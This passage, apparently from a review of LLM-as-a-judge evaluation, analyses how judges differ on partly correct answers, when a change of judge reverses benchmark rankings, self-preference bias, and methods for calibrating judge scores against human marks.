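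Changing only the judge model reversed 4.1% of verdicts on average. The rate was 6.2% for near-unanimous answers and 36.5% for ambiguous ones. The 47 ambiguous answers make up 8% of the test but account for about 70% of the reversals.

Part of that concentration comes from the method, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff sorted the answers by how far the judges agreed, so the groups with less agreement were bound to show more disagreement. But sorting alone cannot produce a pattern this strong, so some answers must divide judges much more than others. If every answer had been equally divisive, each design would have had to dissent at random about 2% of the time to give the overall reversal rate of 4.1%. Only about 28% of the answers would then have been unanimous, compared with 72% in the study, and fewer than one of the 600 would have been ambiguous.

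It is less clear that the answers that divided the judges were partly correct. Judges can also disagree because an answer uses an unfamiliar but equivalent form, or because the official answer is doubtful. Nobody classified the 47 answers by type. The correctness labels don't help identify partly correct answers either, because the judges' own majority verdict set the label for 553 of the 600 answers, and people decided only the ambiguous ones.

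A comparison of prompts gives weak evidence that partial correctness played some part. The longest prompt told judges to reject an answer if any required part was wrong or missing, even when the other parts were right. Accepting wrong answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. The longest prompt also contained other rules and 14 worked examples, so the rule on incomplete answers may not have caused the whole change.

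### Pass/fail marking

Gonzalez and colleagues had judges grade their university proofs pass or fail, which should remove disagreements that come only from how much partial credit each judge gives. They report, without giving figures, that Llama 4 Maverick and other lenient judges still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. They conclude that the partial-credit scale does not cause the leniency.

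That conclusion is sound, but it applies only to the grading scale. Under a pass/fail format, some proofs are still only partly correct, and a lenient judge will pass more of them than a strict one.

The same study's main results show where the judges differ. The first column of figures comes from Gonzalez and colleagues, and the second is calculated from the first and the overall pass rates.

| Judge | Share passed of the proofs that experts failed | Share passed of the proofs that experts passed |
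|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 91% |

The three judges' pass rates differ by up to 37 percentage points on the proofs the experts failed, but by at most 10 points on the proofs the experts passed. Llama's overall pass rate is 16.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's. About 11.9 of those points come from the proofs the experts failed, which are only a third of the total.

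Most of the failed proofs were probably partly correct. The experts' average score for all proofs was 0.795, and passing proofs scored either 0.9 or 1, so the failed proofs must have averaged between 0.37 and 0.58. As none of them scored more than 0.75, at least 48% must have earned some credit. This is the best support for the claim in any of these studies, because it compares judges on answers that people had sorted. But it does not separate the worthless proofs from the partly correct ones, and the error messages show that judges can be too generous with both.

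### The strongest essays

Evidence from essays seems to contradict the claim. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay marking, found that, on marks out of 1,000, the judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. The gap was largest for the best essays, where the formula predicts almost none.

Much of this gap may be an artefact of regression to the mean. Human marks contain some luck. The essays with the highest marks include many that were marked a little too generously, so a perfectly accurate judge would give them lower marks on average. The reverse is true of the essays with the lowest marks. The size of the effect depends on how reliable the human marks are. The Portuguese marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so if they are roughly normally distributed, the top fifth averages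 about 252 points above the mean. If 70% of the variance in the marks reflects real quality, the true quality of those essays averages about 0.7 × 252, or 176 points, above the mean. A perfect judge would then appear about 76 points too harsh on the strongest fifth and 76 points too lenient on the weakest.

The 70% is an assumption, since nobody marked the Portuguese essays twice. It is plausible because the two trained raters' marks for the English essays correlated at .62 to .77. If the assumption is right, the artefact would explain slightly more than half of the difference between the two ends.

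The English essays also allowed a cleaner test. The audit sorted them by the first rater's mark and compared the judges with the second rater, whose luck had no influence on the sorting. The results varied from one set of essays to the next:

- On two of the four sets, all 11 judges became harsher, relative to the second rater, as the essays got better.
- On one set there was no such pattern.
- On a set of long stories, the pattern was reversed, and judges were typically harsher on the weaker ones.

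Judges thus do tend to mark down strong essays in some exams, but not in general, and the 216 points overstate the tendency. The check also measures how far judges' scores are from people's. If all the judges marked strong essays down by the same amount, they would still agree with one another.

The idea of a fully correct answer may also not apply to essays. Hardly any essay is flawless or worthless, so nearly all of them are "partly correct", and h is close to 1. The gap between two judges would then be almost as large as the difference in their c. The formula would fit the 219 points between the harshest and the most lenient judge well, but it would explain very little, because c would be practically the same as the judge's average score.

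### Less room at the ends, and the number of steps

Judges will usually differ most in the middle of a scale. Two marks that average 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 0.10, while two that average 0.5 can differ by as much as 1. Under the Rasch model, a fixed difference in severity also lowers the marks of middling answers much more than those of excellent ones. A general difference in severity would therefore produce large gaps on partly correct answers even if the judges had no particular disagreement over partial credit.

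The number of steps on the scale can hide such a gap or widen it. Suppose one judge thinks an answer deserves 0.4 and another thinks 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 100, they are 20 points apart. If only zero, half and full marks are possible, both give half marks and seem to agree. If the scale is pass or fail, with the line at 0.5, one fails the answer and the other passes it, so they are as far apart as the scale allows.

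The evidence on which scale works best is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted all ratings to a range from 1 to 7. The two finer scales, 0 to 1 with decimals and 0 to 100, came closer to the average human rating. Their typical error was 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. Rounding could account for much of this difference. The human averages fall between whole numbers, and if they are evenly spread, even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would be off by 0.25 on average. A 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, found that judges and people agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

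The labels on the steps can matter more than how many there are. On toxicity, the judges' average bias was 0.13 points on the scale from 1 to 7 and 0.31 on the scale from −3 to 3, though both have seven steps. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read the zero in the middle as "neutral" instead of as moderately toxic. Switching among the other scales moved a judge's average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points. The best scale also depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three judges closest to people on the seven-step sentiment scales, but among the three furthest from them on the scale from 0 to 100.

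### Partial compliance in tests of behaviour

Tests of how a model behaves also have in-between cases. A model asked for something harmful may refuse, comply fully, or give a vague or incomplete version of what the user wanted. If a test reports the share of harmful responses, h in the formula is the share of partly compliant responses, and c is the share of these that the judge counts as harmful. With h at 0.20, two judges that agree on every clear refusal and every clear case of compliance would still report harm rates 10 points apart if one counted a quarter of the partly compliant responses as harmful and the other counted three quarters.

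The toxicity ratings are the nearest evidence, although they concern single sentences rather than responses to requests. On a scale from 1 to 7, two judge designs differed by 0.22 points on average across all sentences, and by up to 1.08 points. For sentiment, they differed by 0.09 on average and by up to 0.43. People also agreed less about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 compared with 0.86 for sentiment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute the difference to toxicity being more subjective. That fits the claim about in-between cases but does not confirm it, because the ratings are not broken down by how toxic people found each sentence.

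### Data sorted by human mark

The calculation with the university proofs can be extended from two groups of answers to every mark on the scale. For any two judges,

gap between their average scores = Σ p_m · d_m

Here p_m is the share of answers that people gave the mark m, and d_m is the average difference between the two judges' scores for those answers. Each term of the sum is the part of the gap that comes from answers with that mark. If judges differ mainly over partly correct answers, the terms for marks between zero and full should make up most of the gap, and d_m should be close to zero for answers given zero or full marks.

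Gonzalez and colleagues have released their proofs, the expert scores and the judges' logs, so other researchers could do this analysis without new marking. The experts failed about 420 proofs. If these are evenly spread over the four marks from 0 to 0.75, there are about 100 at each mark. If the difference between two judges' scores for a proof has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average difference over 100 proofs has a standard error of 0.025. That is precise enough to distinguish a gap of 0.05 or less on worthless proofs from a gap of 0.20 on half-right ones.

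Comparing judges with one another also avoids most of the problem of regression to the mean, because random errors in the human marks do not affect the difference between two judges' scores. These errors can still put some answers in the wrong group, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. Using only proofs on which two experts independently agreed would reduce this problem.

The analysis should also account for judges having less room to differ at the ends of the scale. Researchers could use the Rasch model to fit one severity per judge and calculate the gap between judges that it predicts at each human mark. If the observed gaps match the predictions, the judges differ only in severity, which shows most on partly correct answers. If the gaps on partly correct answers are clearly larger than predicted, the judges disagree about partial credit in particular. Large gaps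 on worthless answers would suggest that some judges give credit for effort or appearance.

To learn which of the four decisions judges disagree about most, researchers would need answers that differ by only one flaw. They could take correct solutions and make four versions of each, one with an isolated slip, one with an early slip that the later steps follow consistently, one with a missing justification, and one with a sound plan that stops halfway. Several judges and at least two human markers would mark the original and every version, which would show how many marks each deducts for each flaw. The flaws should come from real students' work, since AI-written mistakes were much easier for the judges in Mao and colleagues' study to mark.

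## Whether changing the judge changes the ranking or only the level

A judge that gives more partial credit raises some models' scores more than others, and the effect on the ranking depends on how uneven these gains are. If every score rose by the same amount, the order would stay the same, and readers who only wanted to know which model was best could ignore the choice of judge.

### Higher scores in the same order

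Changing the judge can shift the scores without changing the ranking. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that turns past code changes into tests for AI coding agents. On two of these tests, with 105 and 150 tasks, GPT-5.5 marked the agents' work twice and Claude Opus 4.8 marked it once. Opus 4.8 gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents in the same order. The choice of judge accounted for 11% to 24% of the variation in scores. Running GPT-5.5 again accounted for almost none, although up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs.

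This was a fairly easy test of whether a ranking stays the same under a new judge, because a new judge is less likely to reverse the order of candidates whose scores are far apart. The agents seem to have differed mainly in how much effort they could spend on a task, and the differences between their scores were all statistically clear.

*MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine candidates whose scores were closer together. The candidates had to determine whether two versions of a small program behave the same, with the programs written in MLIR, a format that compilers use internally. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-4.1 each marked the same 900 saved responses. GPT-4.1 scored every candidate higher, by 1.21 to 6.67 points out of 100. The top three candidates kept their order, and below them only candidates with adjacent ranks swapped places.

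Both judges come from OpenAI, so judges from different companies might disagree more. A third of the score also doesn't depend on the judge, because a program checks the candidate's main answer against what happened when the code ran. A rise of 6.67 points in the total therefore means a rise of 10 points in the judged part, when that part is scored out of 100. The gains also differed between candidates by up to 5.46 points, enough to reverse a lead smaller than that.

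Scoring part of a benchmark without the judge helps to keep the ranking stable when the judge changes. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants, 11 models ranked in much the same order on one overall measure after a change of judge, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation was only 0.66 on the questions that the judge itself marked. The overall ranking was probably steadier because the benchmark scores its unanswerable questions by keyword, which does not depend on the judge.

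### When partial credit reverses two candidates

The formula f + c·h, which adds partial credit to the share of fully correct answers, also shows when two candidates change places. Candidate A's lead over candidate B is

(f_A − f_B) − c·(h_B − h_A)

If B has more partly correct answers, A's lead shrinks as c grows. It reaches zero at

c* = (f_A − f_B) / (h_B − h_A)

Suppose A has f = 0.50 and h = 0.10, and B has f = 0.40 and h = 0.35. Then c* = 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.

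| Credit for a partly correct answer (c) | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.530 | 0.505 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.540 | 0.540 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.560 | 0.610 | B |

Changing the judge reverses the ranking only if c* lies between 0 and 1 and the two judges' values of c fall on opposite sides of it. The first condition holds only when one candidate has more fully correct answers and the other has fewer wholly wrong ones. Here B has fewer wholly wrong answers, 25% against A's 40%. Judges with c = 0.5 and c = 0.9 would report very different scores, but both would put B ahead because both values are on the same side of c*.

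Switching judges changes the lead by the difference between the judges' values of c multiplied by the difference between the candidates' values of h. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 points, which turns A's lead of 2.5 points into a deficit of 5. If both candidates had the same h, the lead would not change.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example of uneven gains changing a ranking. It scored twelve models on the same 406 items about Indian financial regulation, first by strict matching and then by an AI judge's verdict. Strict matching gives no credit to an answer that is right in substance but in the wrong format, while a judge can give it full credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 18.7 points under the judge and rose from 10th place to 1st. Llama 3.3 70B gained 4.9 points but fell from 3rd to 10th, because every other model gained more. Replacing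 strict matching with a judge is a bigger change than replacing one judge with another, but in both cases the ranking can change if some models gain more than others.

### Judges that favour particular candidates

Partial credit is only one reason why a change of judge might help some candidates more than others. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use a standard equation that covers all of them:

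score = μ + a_j + b_k + γ_jk

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the effect of judge j, b_k is the effect of candidate k, and γ_jk is the interaction, which is whatever judge j adds for candidate k in particular. When one judge marks two candidates, μ and a_j cancel out of the difference between their scores, so only the interaction can make two judges disagree about the order.

*COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest table of judges against candidates. Eleven open models answered questions about images in 158,400 conversations, and each model then judged all of them against reference answers. The harshest judge gave an average score of 40.4%, and the most lenient 72.0%. The candidates' averages over all judges ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%. Choosing a different judge could therefore move a score by about 32 points, slightly more than the gap of about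 30 points between the weakest and strongest candidates.

A reference answer nearly made the judges interchangeable in Lin's study of exam marking, but it clearly did not do so for these judges. These were models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, probably much weaker than Lin's, so the result may mainly show that a judge must be fairly capable to apply an answer key.

Leniency can change the ranking if each model marks its own answers, as the open models did in Teja and colleagues' first round of marking. A lenient model then raises only its own score, so the judge effect no longer cancels out when the models are compared.

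To separate favouritism from leniency, Teja and colleagues subtracted each judge's average and each candidate's average from the scores in the table. The remainder was positive for all eleven models when they judged themselves, averaging 2.6 points and reaching a maximum of 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest candidate. When the models saw the whole image and the complete question at once, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 40.8% by majority vote and the next weakest, Ministral 3 8B, scored 46.3%. Adding 12.9 points to Qwen's score could move it above Ministral, but not above the third weakest candidate, which scored 55.6%.

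A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a fair test has to hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this with judges from four families of open models, which compared pairs of answers. No judge saw its own answers, only those of another model in its family. Compared with the other three judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, the Llama judge by 3.4 and the Gemma judge by 8.4. Looking at one judge alone gives a different picture. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, which looks like a bias of 16 points, but the other three judges also gave Qwen's answers more than half, 54.4%. The Yi judge seems unbiased, with 49.7% for Yi's answers and 50.1% for the others', but the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%.

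Leading commercial models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Each place is one more win against seven rivals, so a model won about 17 more of every 100 comparisons when it judged itself than when the others judged it. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

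The judges probably don't favor their own family deliberately, because naming the models made the bias slightly weaker. A judge may instead prefer text that resembles what it would write. Awuni and colleagues found that their judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although the adjustment cannot prove that familiarity causes the preference.

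Not all judges favour their own model family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.78% lower than the other judges did, while the Gemma and Llama judges favoured theirs by 3.80% and 2.63%. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that its judges were easier on their own families. Benchmark designers therefore have to measure self-preference with their own judges and tasks rather than correct for it with a figure from another study.

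### Two judges with different winners

Two judges can also rank candidates in opposite orders when neither judge is related to the candidates. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways of helping an AI model answer questions about 24 research papers. One system searched the papers for relevant passages, and the other browsed a wiki that the model had compiled from them. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 13 questions with each system, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria.

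| Criterion | Rank correlation between the judges | Gemini's average minus GPT-5.4's |
|---|---|---|
| Claims can be traced to the sources | 0.04 | +2.27 |
| Conflicting findings are named | 0.41 | +1.50 |
| The answer forms a unified whole | 0.65 | +1.12 |
| Findings from two or more papers are connected | 0.81 | +0.19 |

The judges largely agreed on how well an answer connected different papers. But their rankings were almost unrelated when they scored whether its claims could be traced to the sources, and they also disagreed about which system was better on this measure. GPT-5.4 gave the search system an average of 7.00 and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave them 8.15 and 9.69. On one question, GPT-5.4 scored the search system 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini scored them 4 and 10.

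The judges' scores differ by 1.15 points for the search system and 3.38 for the wiki, an average of 2.27. An earlier version of Cochran's paper described the disagreement as mostly a matter of level. The average seems to support that, but subtracting 2.27 from all of Gemini's scores would still leave the wiki ahead.

The low correlation is partly due to Gemini scoring the wiki's answers close to 10 on every criterion, which left little variation to compare. With only 26 answers, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.36 to 0.42, so moderate agreement remains possible. The interval for the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.61 to 0.91, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two criteria.

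Cochran suggests that judges agree more when a criterion has a concrete definition. For example, a judge can count how many papers are connected, but has to form an overall impression of traceability. This is plausible, but four criteria are too few to establish it, and nobody tested whether rewriting a vague criterion in concrete terms improved agreement.

### Close candidates

A small interaction between judge and candidate is enough to reverse a small lead. If two judges differ by 0.3 in the credit they give a partly correct answer, switching to the more lenient judge erases a one-point lead when the trailing candidate has 3.4 percentage points more partly correct answers. Leads of that size are common. In a top ten from the AlpacaEval leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points. The average same-family lift they found, 6.7 points,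 was larger than eight of the nine gaps. The lift and the gaps come from different tests, so this compares only their size and does not show that the leaderboard is wrong.

The MT-Bench results of Zhu and colleagues show how the gap between candidates affects whether changing the judge changes their ranking. The table gives each judge's ranking of the five candidates by average score out of 10.

| Judge | Ranking of the candidates |
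|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini and Qwen 8.02, Claude 7.96, GPT 7.91, Llama 7.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 9.06, Gemini 8.98, GPT 8.81, Llama 8.71, Qwen 8.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT 8.67, Gemini 8.20, Claude 7.91, Llama 6.90, Qwen 6.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 9.88, GPT 9.71, Claude 9.62, Llama 8.58, Qwen 7.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 8.68, Claude 8.52, GPT 8.49, Llama 7.26, Qwen 5.99 |

Every judge except Qwen put Llama fourth and Qwen last. The three leading candidates were closer together, and each came first under at least one judge. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, four of the five judges gave the same ranking.

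*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found a similar pattern with four judges and ten candidates. On AlpacaEval 2, any two judges with complete results disagreed on the order of at most about 3 of the 45 pairs of candidates. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 8 pairs and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 13. The disagreements were concentrated in the middle of the ranking.

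Partial credit may have contributed to the Arena-Hard result. Ayyagari limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which cut off some longer ones. A cut-off answer is often partly correct, so wordy candidates would have a higher h, and judges that treat cut-off answers differently would rank the candidates differently. Ayyagari warns that the results are sensitive to these answers but did not measure how much of the disagreement they caused.

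Rerunning the same judge does not reveal this kind of instability. Ayyagari took 15 pairs in which one model was expected to beat the other, for example because it was newer. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of these expectations in all ten of its runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Three of the other four failed because at least one other judge usually preferred the other model, and the fourth failed because a single run of Sonnet 4.5 went the other way. In one of those three, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3 235B.

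A small lead can be due to chance even when judges agree on it. On Arena-Hard, 6 or 7 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring candidates were too small to distinguish from chance, depending on the judge. Most of that uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly consistent judge would have left nearly as many gaps unresolved. *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers for a similar reason.

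### Fixed pass marks

When models must reach a pass mark, the level of their scores matters even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose an organisation approves any model that scores at least 70, and three models score 62, 66 and 74. Only the third passes, but if switching to a new judge raises every score by 11.5 points, all three pass.

A uniform shift in scores can also change the ranking when each answer is marked pass or fail against a threshold. Most benchmarks from the Meta system count a code change as passed if the judge scores it at least 75 out of 100. A judge that scored every code change 11.5 points higher would also pass those that used to score between 63.5 and 75. Suppose 60% of A's code changes used to pass and 2% fell in that band, while 55% of B's passed and 15% fell in the band. Under the new judge, B would lead by 70% to 62%. Shahidi and colleagues therefore keep the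 judge fixed for each benchmark and advise setting the threshold again whenever the judge changes.

Changing the judge can also change whether a research finding meets its threshold. Cochran decided in advance that the search system would hold its own on simple factual questions if it scored at least as high as the wiki on traceability. It scored 2.00 points higher under GPT-5.4 but 0.67 points lower under Gemini, so the prediction held under only one judge. The plan required averaging the two judges' scores when they disagreed widely, and the average put the search system 0.67 points ahead.

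### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can check for reversals caused by partial credit if a benchmark publishes two figures for each candidate: the share of answers that are fully correct and the share that are at least partly correct. These are the scores at c = 0 and c = 1, and the score changes in a straight line between them, so a candidate that leads on both figures leads at every value of c. In the worked example, A leads by 0.50 to 0.40 on fully correct answers but trails by 0.60 to 0.75 on at least partly correct ones, so the order depends on the judge. Human graders should sort at least a sample of the answers into fully correct, partly correct and wrong, since a lenient judge might count partly correct answers as fully correct.

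This check cannot detect self-preference or disagreements about which answers are right. For those, a benchmark should also publish:

- The saved answers and the verdict on each one from at least two judges, including one from a company with no model among the candidates.
- Each judge's average score for each candidate, so that readers can see whether a change of judge moves all the candidates equally.
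- The agreement between judges on each criterion separately, because an overall figure would have hidden the disagreement in Cochran's study.
- The results of at least five runs of each judge, as Ayyagari recommends, and a list of neighbouring candidates whose scores are too close to separate.
- The pass mark, with the share of candidates or answers that pass under each judge.

Readers can use the published verdicts to calculate a margin of error for the change in A's lead over B between two judges. For each question, they subtract A's lead under one judge from its lead under the other. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, their average over 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points. A benchmark of that size could detect the 7.5-point change in the worked example, but not a change of 2 points. Candidates separated by less than the smallest change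 the benchmark can detect should share a place in the ranking.

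## Whether calibration against human marks closes the gap

Evaluators cannot tell from judges' scores alone which judge is right, so they calibrate a judge by adjusting it or its scores to match human marks. They can change the judge's instructions before it marks, or correct its scores afterwards with a formula. The formulas need anchor answers, which both people and the judge have marked.

### Instructions and marked examples

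The simplest method is to tell a harsh judge to be more generous. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tried this on 28 scripts from a university exam in discrete mathematics. Their first instruction, which required explicit evidence and complete justification, made the judges too harsh, so they added a liberal instruction that allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. The table compares the judges' total marks with the human totals.

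| Judge | Average error, strict | Average error, liberal | Correlation, strict | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.66 | 8.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.46 | 8.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 14.70 | 11.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 15.96 | 11.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.29 | 11.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The liberal instruction reduced the error of every judge, including a sixth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose error fell from 18.39 points to 13.75. But Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human ranking of the students best under the strict instruction, and its agreement with that ranking dropped sharply under the liberal one. A new instruction changes which answers earn credit, so it can change the students' ranking as well as raise their marks.

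With only 28 scripts, that drop could be due to chance. The rough 95% interval is 0.26 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.58, and −0.04 to 0.63 for the correlation of 0.34. The gain in accuracy is more consistent, but Sapkota and Murshed wrote the liberal instruction after seeing how the judges marked, so it still needs a test on another exam. Even the smallest error, 8 points, is large because the human totals spanned only about 30 points.

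Instructions can also make a good judge useless. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) tested 171 combinations of models and settings on 570 students' computer vision exams, which two people had also graded. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. When a short preamble told the judge to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 open models had errors of 8 points or more, and three of these stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused the failures, and one of them, "never give partial credit", was enough by itself to stop two of three models from grading.

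Habibullah and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning five small open models, which means training them further, on about 3,900 marked answers. The models then agreed with the two graders at least as well as a human grader did, and harsh preambles changed their error by at most 0.32 points. The training answers came from the same two exams, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would work on a new exam.

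Evaluators can also tell a judge how often human markers give each grade. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compares 27 prompts that combine three levels of rubric detail, three scoring strategies and three ways of handling the grade distribution: leaving it out, stating it, or stating it with an instruction to counteract bias. Agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution, so a prompt that works at one university may fail at another. A judge given the distribution could also reproduce it without getting better at telling good work from bad.

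Marked examples in the prompt show the judge the scale, but their effect on its marks depends on which examples are chosen. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), examples chosen for their similarity to the new essay often pulled the judge's marks towards the most recent example. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay gave the judge a stable range.

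### A constant offset

The effect of a new instruction is hard to predict. A formula leaves the judge as it is and changes only the scores, and the simplest one adds a constant:

corrected mark = x + (H − J)

Here x is the judge's mark for a new answer, H is the average human mark for the anchor answers, and J is the judge's average mark for the same answers. The formula assumes that the judge's marks differ from human marks by the same number of points, whatever the quality of the answer.

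*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay marking, tested calibration against human marks on the Portuguese essays. The test was exploratory and not part of the plan fixed before data collection. The audit measured root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors than mean absolute error does. On essays outside the anchor set, the judges' average root mean squared error fell from 191 points out of 1,000 without calibration to 167 with 10 human-marked anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

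A short calculation explains why 10 anchors did nearly as well as 100. Let s be the standard deviation, from essay to essay, of the difference between the judge's mark and the human mark. An offset estimated from n anchors has a standard error of s/√n, so the error on a new essay is

s·√(1 + 1/n)

With s = 159 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160, which match the audit's figures exactly. Almost all of the remaining error is s, which no constant can reduce.

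The assumption of equal severity also fails on the two sets of English essays where the judges were harsher on better work. A constant offset there would leave scores too high for the weak essays and too low for the strong ones.

### Linear and equipercentile equating

Linear equating matches the spread of the marks as well as their average:

corrected mark = H + (σ_H/σ_J)·(x − J)

σ_H and σ_J are the standard deviations of the human marks and the judge's marks for the anchors. If the human marks are twice as spread out, an answer one point above the judge's average ends up two points above the human average. The formula assumes that the two sets of marks differ only in average and spread. *CORDIAL* (2026) treats a judge in a similar way, as a noisy sensor with errors in offset, gain (how far it stretches the scale) and concentration, and estimates them from a few human labels.

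Equipercentile equating also allows for a curved relation. It replaces the judge's mark with the human mark that has the same percentile rank:

corrected mark = F_H⁻¹(F_J(x))

F_J(x) is the share of the judge's marks at or below x, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human mark with the same share at or below it. If 30% of the judge's marks are 60 or lower and 30% of the human marks are 70 or lower, a 60 becomes a 70. This can correct a judge that is harsh only on strong answers. The method assumes that the judge and the human markers would rank the answers in the same order. If evaluators calculate F_J from the new answers instead of the anchors, they also assume that both sets are equally good, so a stronger class of students would lose its advantage.

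Two recent methods build on this mapping. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) uses regression to combine the judge's scores for separate traits into one score, then applies the mapping and rounds the result to an allowed mark. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) updates its percentile estimates as new scores arrive.

With 100 anchors, the essay audit reports an error of 154 points for linear equating and 178 for equipercentile equating. The error for linear equating is not reliably different from the 160 points for a constant offset. The audit attributes equipercentile equating's poor result to overfitting, meaning that the method fitted chance features of the anchor sample.

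The figures suggest another explanation. A regression line multiplies the slope of linear equating by r, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. It gives the smallest squared error on single answers that any straight line can achieve. In the audit, σ_H was about 180 points and r averaged about 0.515, so the expected errors are:

- For a regression line, σ_H·√(1 − r²) = 154 points.
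- For any method that matches the human average and spread, σ_H·√(2(1 − r)) = 177 points.

The audit's "linear equating" was therefore probably a regression line, and equipercentile equating would have had an error of about 177 points even with unlimited anchors.

Whether regression or equating is better depends on how evaluators use the marks. Regression pulls marks towards the average. With a correlation of 0.515, the corrected marks have a standard deviation of 93 points, about half that of the human marks, so hardly any essay would get a very high or very low mark. Equating preserves the human spread but makes larger errors on individual essays.

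Flexible corrections need more anchors than linear ones. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a linear correction with a flexible one that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. With 100 anchors, the linear correction reproduced the human distribution better, and the two had about the same error on single items. With 1,500, the flexible correction was better on every measure. Both kept the average within 0.08 points of the human average on a 1-to-5 scale.

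A calibration formula that uses only the judge's mark cannot separate answers that the judge marked the same. In Zhang and Yang's study, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the research proposals the same score, so calibrating its scores could not have separated those proposals.

### Pass marks after calibration

Calibration greatly changed pass/fail decisions in the essay audit but left many of them wrong. Taking the human marks as correct and 600 as the pass mark, Amazon Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. An offset calculated from 100 anchors cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so 26% of essays still got the wrong result. Linear equating gave the same figures, and equipercentile equating gave 14% wrongful fails and 14% wrongful passes.

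A judge whose marks correlate with the human marks at only 0.47 can be expected to make errors on this scale. If both sets of marks are normally distributed and half of the essays pass under each, the share that pass under one and fail under the other is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That share is 34% when r is 0.47, and somewhat less when the pass mark is further from the middle. Reducing it to 10% would require a correlation of 0.95.

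Random variation in the human marks causes some of these errors, but trained raters can make far fewer. On one set of English essays, the audit treated the second rater's marks as correct. The uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of the essays, compared with 4% for the first rater.

### Correction by error rates

When a judge only passes or fails answers, evaluators can correct for its two kinds of error separately. Let θ be the share of answers that people would pass, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's pass rate is

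p = q₁·θ + (1 − q₀)·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

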